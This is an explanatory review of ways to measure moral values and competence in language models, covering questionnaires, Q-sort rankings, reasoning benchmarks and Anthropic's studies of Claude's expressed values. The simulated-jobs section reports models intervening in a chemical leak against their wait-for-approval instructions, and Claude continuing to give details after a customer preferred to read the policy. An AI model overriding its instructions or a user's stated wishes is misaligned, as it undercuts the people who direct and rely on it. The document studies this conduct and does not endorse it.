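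Model judges may share a bias with models' self-descriptions. For responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, though the difference is barely significant (p = 0.04) and Contreras treats it as suggestive. In the advice study, where GPT-4o did the scoring, such a bias would have made the MFQ-30 look better at predicting advice, so it is unlikely to explain the poor result.

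His study rules out one explanation for the gap, because he asked about traits on which models demonstrably differ. It is weaker evidence about moral values, since none of the five factors is a moral foundation. He also asked models to describe their own habits, whereas most MFQ-30 statements call for an opinion about right and wrong. A model could describe its own caution inaccurately and still apply its stated view of cheating whenever a user asks for help with an exam.

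## Questionnaires and rankings built on other theories of value

Some alternatives to MFT avoid some of its weaknesses, but there is little evidence that any of them works on language models. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry derives moral values from problems of cooperation, so his list has a better justification than MFT's. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz tested his theory of basic values in 20 countries, but it covers much more than morality. In a 2026 study, models ranked moral statements instead of rating them, so they couldn't rate everything high. But when the researchers reworded the instructions for one model, its new ranking had little in common with the old one.

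### What Curry thinks is missing

In Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, Curry objects that MFT's list doesn't follow from any theory, and that Haidt openly prefers an "ad hoc" approach. MFT's proponents hold that morality makes cooperative social life possible. Yet their list has no foundation for four well-established kinds of cooperation:

- helping relatives (kin altruism)
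- returning favors (reciprocal altruism)
- costly displays of status, such as bravery or generosity (competitive altruism)
- respecting what other people already possess

Curry also thinks that two of the foundations, care and purity, don't belong. In his view, care lumps together helping a child, a friend and a stranger, which people do for different reasons. He sees purity as being about avoiding disease, which is no more a problem of cooperation than avoiding predators. Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, point out that avoiding rotten fruit isn't a moral matter, but coughing in public without covering your mouth is. Defenders of dyadic morality also deny that purity is a separate domain, but on the grounds that people see impure acts as harmful.

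Graham and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2013. They called their original list somewhat "arbitrary" and invited other researchers to add, merge or eliminate foundations. They defended the theory largely by its usefulness to researchers, or "pragmatic validity" in the words of their subtitle.

That defense is reasonable for a research program but weaker for a measure. If a language model put keeping promises above everything else, its five foundation scores would not show it well. The MFQ-2 splits fairness in two but adds none of the four kinds of cooperation that Curry says are missing.

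### Seven problems of cooperation

According to Curry's own theory, morality-as-cooperation, morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. He takes these problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on others' choices. Cooperation requires a non-zero-sum game, in which both players can gain.

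Property is a good example. Suppose two people want a basket of food that is worth 4 to either of them. If they fight, the winner gets the food and the loser suffers an injury that costs 10. With equal chances of winning, each can expect

(4 − 10) / 2 = −3

If they instead agree that whoever finds the basket keeps it, and each finds it half the time, each can expect 4 / 2 = 2. Both are better off respecting possession, so the theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of doing so and condemn theft. Curry and colleagues make the same kind of argument for six other domains.

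| Domain | Problem | Questionnaire item: "Whether or not someone..." |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Helping relatives, who share one's genes | "acted to protect their family" |
| Group | Coordinating with others | "worked to unite a community" |
| Reciprocity | Stopping free riders | "kept their promise" |
| Heroism | Settling a conflict by displaying strength | "was brave" |
| Deference | Settling a conflict by giving way | "disobeyed orders" |
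| Fairness | Dividing a disputed resource | "took more than others" |
| Property | Recognizing who had something first | "kept something that didn't belong to them" |

This derivation is better than MFT's, but the number of domains doesn't follow from game theory. Curry and colleagues count "at least" seven types of cooperation and expect to find more. They treat heroism and deference as separate domains, although both settle the same contests, but group gratitude, trust and forgiveness under reciprocity.

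The questionnaire also departs from the theory in places. In game theory, two sides divide a resource according to their bargaining power, so they get equal shares only if they are equally powerful. But one of the questionnaire's fairness statements is that current levels of inequality in society are unfair. This is close to a political opinion, like the MFQ-30's statement about inheritance.

### Testing the cooperation questionnaire

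Like the MFQ-30, the cooperation questionnaire has a relevance half and an agreement half. Curry and colleagues began with 154 items and kept 42, three per domain in each half. They then compared people's answers with random data to see how many factors each half of both questionnaires contained. There should be seven in each half of the cooperation questionnaire and five in each half of the MFQ-30.

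| Questionnaire and sample | Relevance half | Agreement half |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, 1,392 British adults | 7 | 7 |
| Cooperation, 469 American adults | 7 | 5 |
| MFQ-30, 1,042 British adults | 3 | 5 |
| MFQ-30, the same 469 American adults | 2 | 4 |

The five factors in the MFQ-30's agreement half did not match the five foundations, and one consisted of a single item about gender roles. The American results are the fairer test of the cooperation questionnaire, because the researchers chose its items using the British answers.

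In confirmatory analyses, the relevance half of the cooperation questionnaire reached the 0.90 cut-off for CFI in both countries, but the agreement half did not in either. The customary cut-off is stricter, at 0.95, and the MFQ-30's relevance half also reached 0.90 in Britain. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* also reports that the relevance half fit well and the agreement half fit poorly. In an Italian sample, both halves supported the seven domains.

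For fairness and property, the two halves hardly correlated. Someone may consider damage to property highly relevant to right and wrong and still think it acceptable for a starving person to steal food. Curry and colleagues therefore advise against simply adding the halves together.

The property statements are also flawed because they are the only reverse-worded items, as the researchers acknowledge. A language model that agreed with every statement would score high on six domains and low on property, and might appear to oppose private ownership. Meyer and colleagues traced most of the differences between models on a personality test to such response habits, so the risk is real.

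Scores on the questionnaire also only weakly predicted how well people followed COVID-19 rules. Curry and colleagues don't report whether the questionnaire's loadings and intercepts were equal in Britain and the United States, so even those two countries' average scores may not be comparable.

### Values in 60 societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory using anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies instead of a questionnaire. Coders read 3,460 relevant paragraphs from these descriptions and recorded whether each presented any of the seven kinds of cooperation as morally good or bad.

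This produced 962 observations, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance, but seven other paragraphs described them approving of respect for property. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 societies, helping family in 47, helping one's group in 44, reciprocity in 43, respecting superiors in 35, bravery in 32 and fairness in only 9.

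The low figure for fairness may say more about the coding than about the societies. The authors counted only the division of a disputed resource, while an independent coder also counted ordinary sharing. They agreed on 87 percent of paragraphs, but because so few mentioned fairness, they would have agreed on about 85 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was

(0.870 − 0.849) / (1 − 0.849) = 0.14

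They settled these disagreements by discussion. The coding rules also favored positive results, since the mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval.

The study is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperation, but it can't show that morality consists only of cooperation. In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that people also moralize sex and the treatment of the dead. Outrage at a man who had sex with a pig, for example, has little to do with whether he is a good cooperator. Bloom also asks why people see cooperation as a duty, rather than just liking it the way they like ice cream.

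Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies with the same values ranked them differently, some putting family before the group and others doing the reverse. If so, learning that a language model approves of all seven values tells us very little about how it would choose between them.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz studies what people want in life, including their moral values. His theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A later version divides them into 19.

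Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) is opposite self-enhancement. The theory therefore predicts which values people will tend to hold together, and the circle would be wrong if people who valued power also tended to value universalism but not achievement.

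In 1992, Schwartz analyzed ratings of 56 values from 40 samples of students and teachers in 20 countries, with about 200 people in each. He mapped the values so that those with similar patterns of ratings lay close together. According to Curry and colleagues' summary, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism were "close to universals." Similar maps in two countries are comparable to configural invariance, which isn't enough for comparing the countries' average scores.

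Researchers often use Schwartz's 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to each person described. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) gives examples, including a woman who wants to be rich and own expensive things and another who likes to be creative. Wanting money isn't a moral judgment, and someone can want it while believing that greed is wrong. A language model may also rate itself as not at all like the first woman simply because it can't own anything.

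The moral part of Schwartz's circle overlaps with MFT. In Curry and colleagues' American sample, how relevant people rated authority correlated at 0.50 with how much they valued conformity. Purity correlated at 0.59 with valuing devoutness but only 0.35 with valuing cleanliness, which suggests that the MFQ-30's purity items measure religiosity more than disgust.

*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes giving the portraits to Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. *Value Portrait* (2025) describes writing new items for testing models and checking that people's answers to them correlate with their scores on established value questionnaires. These correlations show what the items measure in people, but the items could measure something else in a model.

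### Sorting 140 statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had people and language models rank the same 140 moral statements. They used a Q-sort, in which respondents place statements in columns that each hold a fixed number. The nine columns ran from +4 (highest priority) to −4 (lowest) and held 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements.

The researchers labeled each statement with one of Schwartz's 19 values and added labels from MFT and morality-as-cooperation. The statements cover Schwartz's values unevenly, with 42 representing concern for everyone's welfare and justice and none representing humility, excitement or control of resources. Some statements combine two ideas, such as teaching children to respect their elders but also to question injustice, so a reader can't tell from a high rank which idea the respondent cares about.

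Thirty-five people completed the sort. The researchers then correlated people with one another, rather than items, to find groups who sorted alike. Every sort contains the same 140 numbers, which average zero and have squares that add up to 640, so the correlation between two people is

r = 1 − D / 1,280

where D is the sum of the squared differences between their sorts. If they place 100 statements one column apart and agree on the other 40, D is 100 and r is 0.92.

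The analysis produced three viewpoints. The table lists the names the researchers gave them and paraphrases some of the statements in each viewpoint's top and bottom columns.

| Viewpoint | People | Top column | Bottom column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic Protection | 22 | Respect people's right to say no | Unequal pay for the same work is unjust |
| Civic Decency | 8 | People should choose their own partners, careers and beliefs | Protect people from harm, even at personal sacrifice |
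| Liberty & Accountability | 5 | Don't leave vulnerable people to suffer alone | Governments shouldn't tightly control information |

The names don't fit the viewpoints they label. "Civic Decency" is mostly about personal freedom, and "Liberty & Accountability" is mostly about caring for people. The researchers may have attached the names to the wrong viewpoints. This wouldn't affect the similarity scores, which depend only on the numbers, but it would mislead anyone who relied on the names.

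The column labels are also misleading. The bottom column is labeled "extremely unacceptable", but hardly anyone thinks equal pay is extremely unacceptable. Respondents had to put eight statements there even if they agreed with all 140.

### How similar the models were

The 12 models came from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each ranked the statements ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7, for a total of 240 sorts. A program then put the top eight statements in the +4 column, the next 12 in the +3 column, and so on.

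To compare structures, Zheng and colleagues treated each statement as a point with three coordinates, its scores in the three human viewpoints. Choosing one's own partner, career and beliefs is at (−1, 4, −1), and protecting people from harm at personal sacrifice is at (−2, −4, 3). The distance between them is

√(1² + 8² + 4²) = 9

For each model, they used principal component analysis to find the three main ways in which its ten sorts differed, which gave every statement three coordinates again. They then calculated two similarity scores. For φ, they rotated the human points to match the model's as closely as possible and correlated the coordinates. For ρ, they took the distances between all 9,730 pairs of statements and calculated the rank correlation between the human distances and the model's.

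The table shows the results for seven models at a temperature of 0.

| Model | Average correlation between runs | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | Undefined | Undefined |

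All of these similarities are low. The researchers don't report what random rankings would score, but unrelated sets of points would also score above zero (around 0.1, by a rough calculation) because φ uses the best possible rotation.

A more basic problem is that the human coordinates describe what three groups of people prioritize, while the model's describe how its own repeated answers vary. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which removes the priorities that a model expresses every time. If a model always ranks helping the vulnerable at the top and seeking status at the bottom, and only its rankings of some statements about politeness change, its structure will consist almost entirely of those politeness statements.

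A model that gives the same ranking every time has no structure to compare, even if that ranking matches a human viewpoint exactly. This is why Qwen3-32B has no score. Among the nine models with a φ at temperature 0, the less consistent ones tended to score higher (a rank correlation of −0.75). Zheng and colleagues treat consistency and similarity to people as separate properties, but the method may lower the scores of more consistent models.

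The study also compared each model's average ranking with the closest human viewpoint, which is easier to interpret. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. To interpret even these figures, readers would need to know how well one person's sort matches viewpoints built from other people's sorts, which the study doesn't report.

### What forced ranking fixes

Forced ranking prevents models from rating everything high, because each column holds a fixed number of statements. It also reveals priorities among statements that most people would endorse. But it discards the overall strength of a respondent's convictions, as subtracting the binding mean from the individualizing mean does. Someone who cares deeply about all 140 statements and someone who barely cares about any can produce the same ranking.

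A model also has to return a complete ranking even if it has no preferences. Qwen3-8B gave the same ranking of 140 statements in all ten runs, even at a temperature of 0.7. It may have had firm priorities, or it may have returned the statements in the order it received them. Shuffling the list before each run would distinguish the two.

Nor does ranking solve the problem of wording. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1 and ran each version three times, the average rankings from the two versions correlated at only 0.10 at a temperature of 0 and 0.30 at 0.7. Random variation can't explain this. Single runs with the same wording correlated at 0.48, so averages of three runs should correlate at about

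(3 × 0.48) / (1 + 2 × 0.48) = 0.73

The human comparison group is another weakness. The researchers recruited all 35 people through personal networks, and 31 were under 35. They lived in 22 countries, but the statements were in English, which was a native language for only six. Removing any one person changed the viewpoints little, but another 35 people might have produced different viewpoints.

### The alternatives compared with MFT

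The table applies the tests from the earlier sections to the three alternatives.

| Test | Morality-as-cooperation | Schwartz's values | Q-sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Stronger than MFT's, though the number of domains is a judgment | Predicts which values conflict, but covers more than morality | Borrows its statements' labels from the other theories |
| Factor structure | Good for relevance questions, mixed for agreement | Tested in 20 countries in 1992 | Three viewpoints from 35 people |
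| Invariance | Not shown, even between Britain and the United States | A similar circle doesn't make averages comparable | Not tested |
| Evidence on models | Mostly about labeling text | Questionnaires given to several models | One study of 12 models |

Labeling the values in a text is a different task from holding values. For example, *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used language models to detect Curry's seven domains in descriptions of societies.

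The Q-sort has the most useful format for describing a model's priorities, and its main flaws can be fixed. Researchers could give the 140 statements to several hundred people, shuffle the order, use several wordings, and compare average rankings directly. If a model's ranking still changed with the wording, they would have good reason to doubt that the model has a fixed order of priorities.

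## Tests of moral reasoning, sensitivity and conduct

Questionnaires and Q-sorts record which moral statements a language model endorses. Other tests examine whether a model notices what matters in a case, reasons from it and acts on it. These tests don't depend on people or models having five foundations, but their results conflict. In 2026, one group of researchers found that models identify much the same moral features in a case when irrelevant material is added around it. Another group found that rewording a case could completely reverse what a model did.

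### Right answers for the right reasons

In February 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* that existing tests measure whether a model produces appropriate moral outputs (moral performance), but not whether it does so for morally relevant reasons (moral competence). The difference matters most in untested cases. A model that copies a sensible policy for allocating donor organs from a similar case in its training data may make a serious mistake when an important detail changes.

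UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, describes the main obstacles to testing for moral competence. Models have read the standard moral dilemmas along with the commentary on them, so a good answer may be an imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports that Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem." Moral considerations also interact. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Finally, people and cultures legitimately disagree, so many cases have no single correct answer to score against.

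In adversarial tests, researchers try to make a model fail by giving it new cases that resemble familiar ones but differ in some important way. One of Haas and colleagues' examples involves artificial insemination and a complicated family tree. A model that has only learned to condemn anything resembling incest might condemn this too, although no relatives have had sex. Researchers can also change the format of a question. In earlier work, some models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

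Confirmatory tests look for positive evidence of competence. If a lie hides a gambling debt instead of a surprise party, the model's verdict should change, and the debt should be the reason. A model that condemns every lie would fail this test, but it would pass one that changes only an irrelevant detail, such as the day the lie is told. A model that reacts to every detail might pass the first test and fail the second, so researchers need both kinds.

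Haas and colleagues suggest that addressing disagreement may require a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. That would help, but people within a culture disagree too. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose testing whether a model is reasonable instead of whether it is correct. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This approach doesn't need one right answer per case, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable.

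### Cases that point out what matters

Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities. MFT was the most common theoretical framework, used in nine of them. In 52, researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, usually human judgments. None checked whether a model's stated justification was the real basis for its verdict.

Snoswell and colleagues object mainly that nearly all the evaluations used short, tidy cases in which almost every sentence is morally relevant. In a vignette about a student who cheats on a test, the cheating is the only thing to notice. They compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a long email thread that contains evidence of fraud, the chatbot has to notice that evidence itself.

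*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this affects the results. Six models and members of the public were asked to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. About 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being asked to solve the cases themselves.

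The researchers converted these comparisons into a score, β, for each model, with the human answers set at zero. The probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

In the first experiment, which used 12 published vignettes, judges preferred GPT-4o's answer about 58 percent of the time for identifying relevant features (β = 0.33). No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five skills.

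In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded language and mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β for identifying features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means judges preferred its answer only 41 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people. GPT-4o lost its lead but was not significantly worse, though it may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to rewrite the cases.

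Kilov and colleagues concluded that ordinary vignettes make models look more competent than they are. That is plausible, but the models may also have seen the published vignettes during training, and different people wrote the human answers in the two experiments. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. This favoured the humans, so the models' success in the first experiment is more impressive and their failure in the second is weaker evidence against them.

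Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment. Moral training may not help with everyday cases, or the judges may have been unable to recognize its benefits. If they were unable to recognize them, their preferences are also a doubtful measure of the models' reasoning.

### Adding distractions to the same case

In July 2026, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues reported a cleaner experiment in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They presented the same case with and without distractions, using a set of 1,000 cases called MORPH-1K. Moral sensitivity here means identifying the morally relevant features of a situation and using them as the basis for action.

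Researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list every morally relevant feature of each case in a set. They then put an unrelated emotional story or an unrelated chat before the case, or added irrelevant details to the case itself. A morally sensitive model should still list the same features. This can be checked without a human answer key or another model as judge.

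To compare two lists, the researchers used a separate language model to turn the features into lists of numbers, so that features with similar meanings have a high cosine similarity. They matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the results:

similarity = (1/n) Σ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is one of the n features in the first list, and bⱼ is a feature in the second. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 for every model. A model's answers about unrelated cases had an average similarity of only 0.57 to 0.69.

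These results show that the models did not lose track of the case, but the measure could easily miss smaller failures. Suppose a model lists ten features of the original case, and a distraction makes it forget that the victim was a child. The other nine features have a similarity of 0.87, and the closest match for the missing one is 0.61, about the level for unrelated cases. The average is

(9 × 0.87 + 0.61) / 10 = 0.84

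That would be an ordinary score in this study, even though the model left out what may be the most important fact. The researchers also tested a very small model, and under several conditions its scores fell to around the level for unrelated cases. This shows that the measure can detect a collapse, but not that it can detect a single serious omission. Comparing two sets of answers to the same undistracted case would show how much similarity to expect when nothing has changed.

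Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well by giving the same generic list for every case. Their comparison with unrelated cases partly solves this, because such a model's answers to unrelated cases would be just as similar. A harder problem is that the test assumes the model identified the right features. A model that overlooked the child both times would give consistent but wrong answers.

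The new result also doesn't overturn the 2025 one. The researchers favored cases for MORPH-1K that scored high on a dictionary of moral words, so the relevant features were probably easy to spot even among distractions. They had deliberately removed such cues in the 2025 study.

### Using the foundations only to choose topics

MORPH-1K uses MFT to cover a wide range of subjects, but doesn't measure any foundations. The researchers gave each of the five foundations a positive and a negative side, such as care and harm, which makes ten topics. Each topic can be paired with eight topics from other foundations, which adds (10 × 8) / 2 = 40 combinations, for a total of 50. They combined each of these with four social settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders, and usually chose five cases for each of the 200 resulting categories.

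Most criticisms of MFT do not undermine this use of it. Even if loyalty and authority turn out to be a single trait, the test still includes cases about betraying a friend and defying a boss. Even if people condemn impure acts only because they perceive harm, the purity cases still differ from the others. The researchers call the theory a "sampling scaffold" and say they could replace it without changing how the test works.

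These tests do need a reasonably complete list of topics. Curry's criticism that MFT neglects property and returning favors is therefore more relevant here than the failure to find five factors. A model could do well on all 50 combinations and still overlook that someone is using a neighbor's land without permission.

### Scoring answers against philosophers' criteria

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 cases that scores moral reasoning instead of verdicts. For each case, philosophers listed what a good answer should or shouldn't do. For example, it should identify who would be affected. A language model then checks each answer against the list. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models met 77.5 percent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5 percent of those about logical reasoning.

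*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the benchmark underestimates models. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written open-ended answers, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria too. The table shows the percentage of the philosophers' considerations, weighted by importance, that appeared in the lists from some of the models. It also shows how the same models' ordinary answers scored on the same 100 cases.

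| Model | Considerations in its criteria | Score for its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models evidently know about far more considerations than they mention in an ordinary answer. But Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing criteria, which suggests this task requires little reasoning. A long list can include most of the considerations that matter without showing which should decide the case.

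Zhu and Lazar also found 2.26 times as many considerations unique to the models' lists as to the philosophers'. Many of the models' unique considerations were about how to write a good answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or admitting uncertainty. Excluding two categories, one for practical wisdom and framing and one for epistemic humility, leaves 2,360 considerations unique to the models and 1,715 unique to the philosophers, a ratio of 1.38. Practical wisdom is arguably part of morality, so excluding all of it may be too strict, but the models' advantage on duties and consequences is much smaller than the overall ratio.

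Some of the philosophers' criteria also combined several requirements, so an answer could make the main point and still fail. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria it flagged as too specific and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The rewriting changed 44 percent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

They conclude that models reason better than the original scores suggested. But the new criteria may be too easy. After the rewrite, the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost as high as GPT-5.4 at 89.9. To test which explanation is right, researchers could ask other philosophers to write ordinary answers and score them with both sets of criteria. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without human scores, nobody knows whether meeting 60 percent of the criteria is good or bad.

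Lazar is an author of all four papers in this line of research, including the pessimistic 2025 one. The more optimistic results therefore don't come from a competing group of researchers, but they aren't independent confirmation either.

### Stating what a foundation score assumes

The conclusions of all these studies depend on assumptions that aren't visible in the scores. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) propose in *Theory Trace Card* that researchers publish a short card with every test of a social or moral ability. The card states the theory behind the test, which parts of that theory the test covers, the task and scoring method, and what the results do and don't support.

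The idea comes from the psychologist Michael Kane, who argued that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself. An interpretation depends on three inferences: from the answers to a score, from the score to how the test-taker would answer other questions of the same kind, and from there to behavior outside the test. The card below is for an invented study in which a language model took the MFQ-30 and scored 2.0 out of 5 on loyalty.

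| Part of the card | Entry for the loyalty score |
|---|---|
| Theory | MFT, which treats loyalty as one of five distinct foundations |
| What the test covers | Loyalty to groups, with two of the six items about one's country |
| Task and scoring | The model rates six items from 0 to 5, ten times each with one wording, and the researchers average the ratings |
| What the score supports | The model gives these items fairly low ratings under this prompt |
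| What it doesn't support | The model values authority more than loyalty, is less loyal than people, or would betray a user |
| Known limitations | People's answers barely separate loyalty from authority, a model has no country, and reversing the answer options can change its ratings |

A card like this would make it harder to turn a few ratings into a claim about a model's character, but, as Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge, it wouldn't make the assumptions true.

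Their own example also shows that the process can leave a doubtful inference in place. In their card for a fairness test, the model earns points for agreeing with people's judgments, and they state that good performance supports "reasoning aligned with the Fairness foundation." But a model could agree with people by predicting their answers, without reasoning about fairness. Researchers should therefore add the evidence for each inference, or write "none" where they have none.

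### Inferring values from real conversations

Researchers can study what a model says to users instead of giving it a test. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic used its Claude models to identify the values expressed in Claude's responses to real users. The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to influence a response, from human well-being to factual accuracy. They found more than 3,000 values and grouped them into five broad domains.

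In July 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which reduced the list to 339 values. Claude read 309,815 conversations and marked each value as present or absent. The researchers then looked for groups of values that tended to occur together, while controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. They found four main contrasts:

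- deference or caution
- warmth or rigor
- depth or brevity
- candor or execution (getting a polished result)

These four contrasts look more like differences in working style than like moral foundations. Some resemble tendencies in Contreras's questionnaire for models, such as deference, guardedness and verbosity. But the four contrasts account for only 15 percent of the variation in Claude's expressed values between conversations.

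The differences between models were also small. Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations toward caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 toward deference, a gap of 0.38. If the scores follow bell curves with the usual spread, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 percent of the time. This difference is enough to matter over millions of conversations, but a user might not notice it in a single conversation.

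Claude also expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and more rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic notes that two people asking about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian could get different impressions of its quality. Comparing languages this way has the same problem as comparing questionnaire scores between countries. If polite Arabic normally contains more compliments, Claude may label a reply as warm that an Arabic speaker would find neutral. Native speakers could check this by rating a sample of conversations.

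This method's strength is that it uses real requests, including ones no researcher would have thought of. Its main weakness is that Claude is judging Claude's replies. Another is that the values a model expresses may not guide what it does. For example, it can write about honesty in a reply that leaves out an inconvenient fact.

Outside researchers also can't easily repeat the work because the conversations are private. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which outside groups, including the evaluator METR, write fixed questions that Claude answers about a sample of conversations. The pilot could allow a more direct test of a foundation. For example, researchers could find conversations in which a user must choose between protecting a colleague and telling the truth, and count how often Claude favors each.

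### Choices in simulated jobs

Jung and colleagues' advice dilemmas measured what models told other people to do. Libert and colleagues had nine models make decisions themselves in three simulated jobs. In the first, a model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for approval, but an engineer asks it to intervene immediately. In the second, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it decides whether to answer a question about data privacy directly or just link to the policy.

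The researchers gave each model five wordings of each case at five levels of seriousness. For the leak, the levels ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They also included versions in which everyone involved agreed on one option and the relevant authority allowed it. Each model made 10,500 decisions in total.

The researchers didn't decide which choice was right in the ambiguous cases. Like transitivity, their four conditions are minimum requirements for any coherent set of values:

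- Stability: rewording the case doesn't change the choice.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the model doesn't switch back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the model doesn't choose as if it were flipping a coin.
- Pareto viability: the model picks the option that everyone prefers and the authority permits, when there is one.

No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Changing the wording shifted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points at one level of seriousness. With 100 runs per wording, chance can't explain a difference that large. Claude was consistently open with the customer who asked about data privacy, but it sometimes kept giving details even after learning that its documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the policy online.

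The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four conditions' scores. Decisiveness is

D = 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of acting at each level of seriousness. The table shows three invented models with perfect scores on the other three conditions.

| Behavior as the danger rises | Probability of acting at the five levels | Decisiveness | Overall score |
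|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Acts once the danger is serious | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Becomes gradually more likely to act | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

The score can't distinguish a model that ignores how dangerous the leak is from one that intervenes only when the danger is serious. In the study, several models followed the engineer's request at every level of danger and scored close to 1. Libert and colleagues defend this as a stable preference that an authority can override. Such a preference is consistent, but a confirmatory test of moral competence should also require the model to respond to the danger.

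Libert and colleagues suggest that language model agents, as they currently exist, cannot be aligned with human values. Three scripted cases with two options each are too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. But the effect of wording is a serious problem even if it occurs only in some jobs, since no company can predict exactly how every situation will be worded.

These results are compatible with those from MORPH-1K. A model can list the same considerations every time but weigh them differently, so that a small rewording changes its decision. The models in the MORPH-1K study also used extended reasoning, which may have made their answers more stable.

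### What the methods assume, show and cost

| Method | Main assumption | What it can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation questionnaire | The items share a trait that affects behavior | Which statements a model endorses | Very little |
| People compare answers | The judges recognize good moral reasoning | Whether people prefer a model's analysis to a human one | Nearly 600 judges per experiment |
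| Philosophers' criteria | The criteria describe a good answer | Which considerations a model raises | More than 23,000 expert-written criteria |
| Distractions added to a case | The model understood the original case | Whether irrelevant material changes the features it lists | Many model runs, but few human ratings |
| Real conversations | Claude labels values correctly in every language | Which values a model expresses to users | About 105 million labels, plus access to private data |
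| Simulated jobs | The scripted choice resembles a real one | Whether wording or stakes change what a model does | 10,500 decisions per model |

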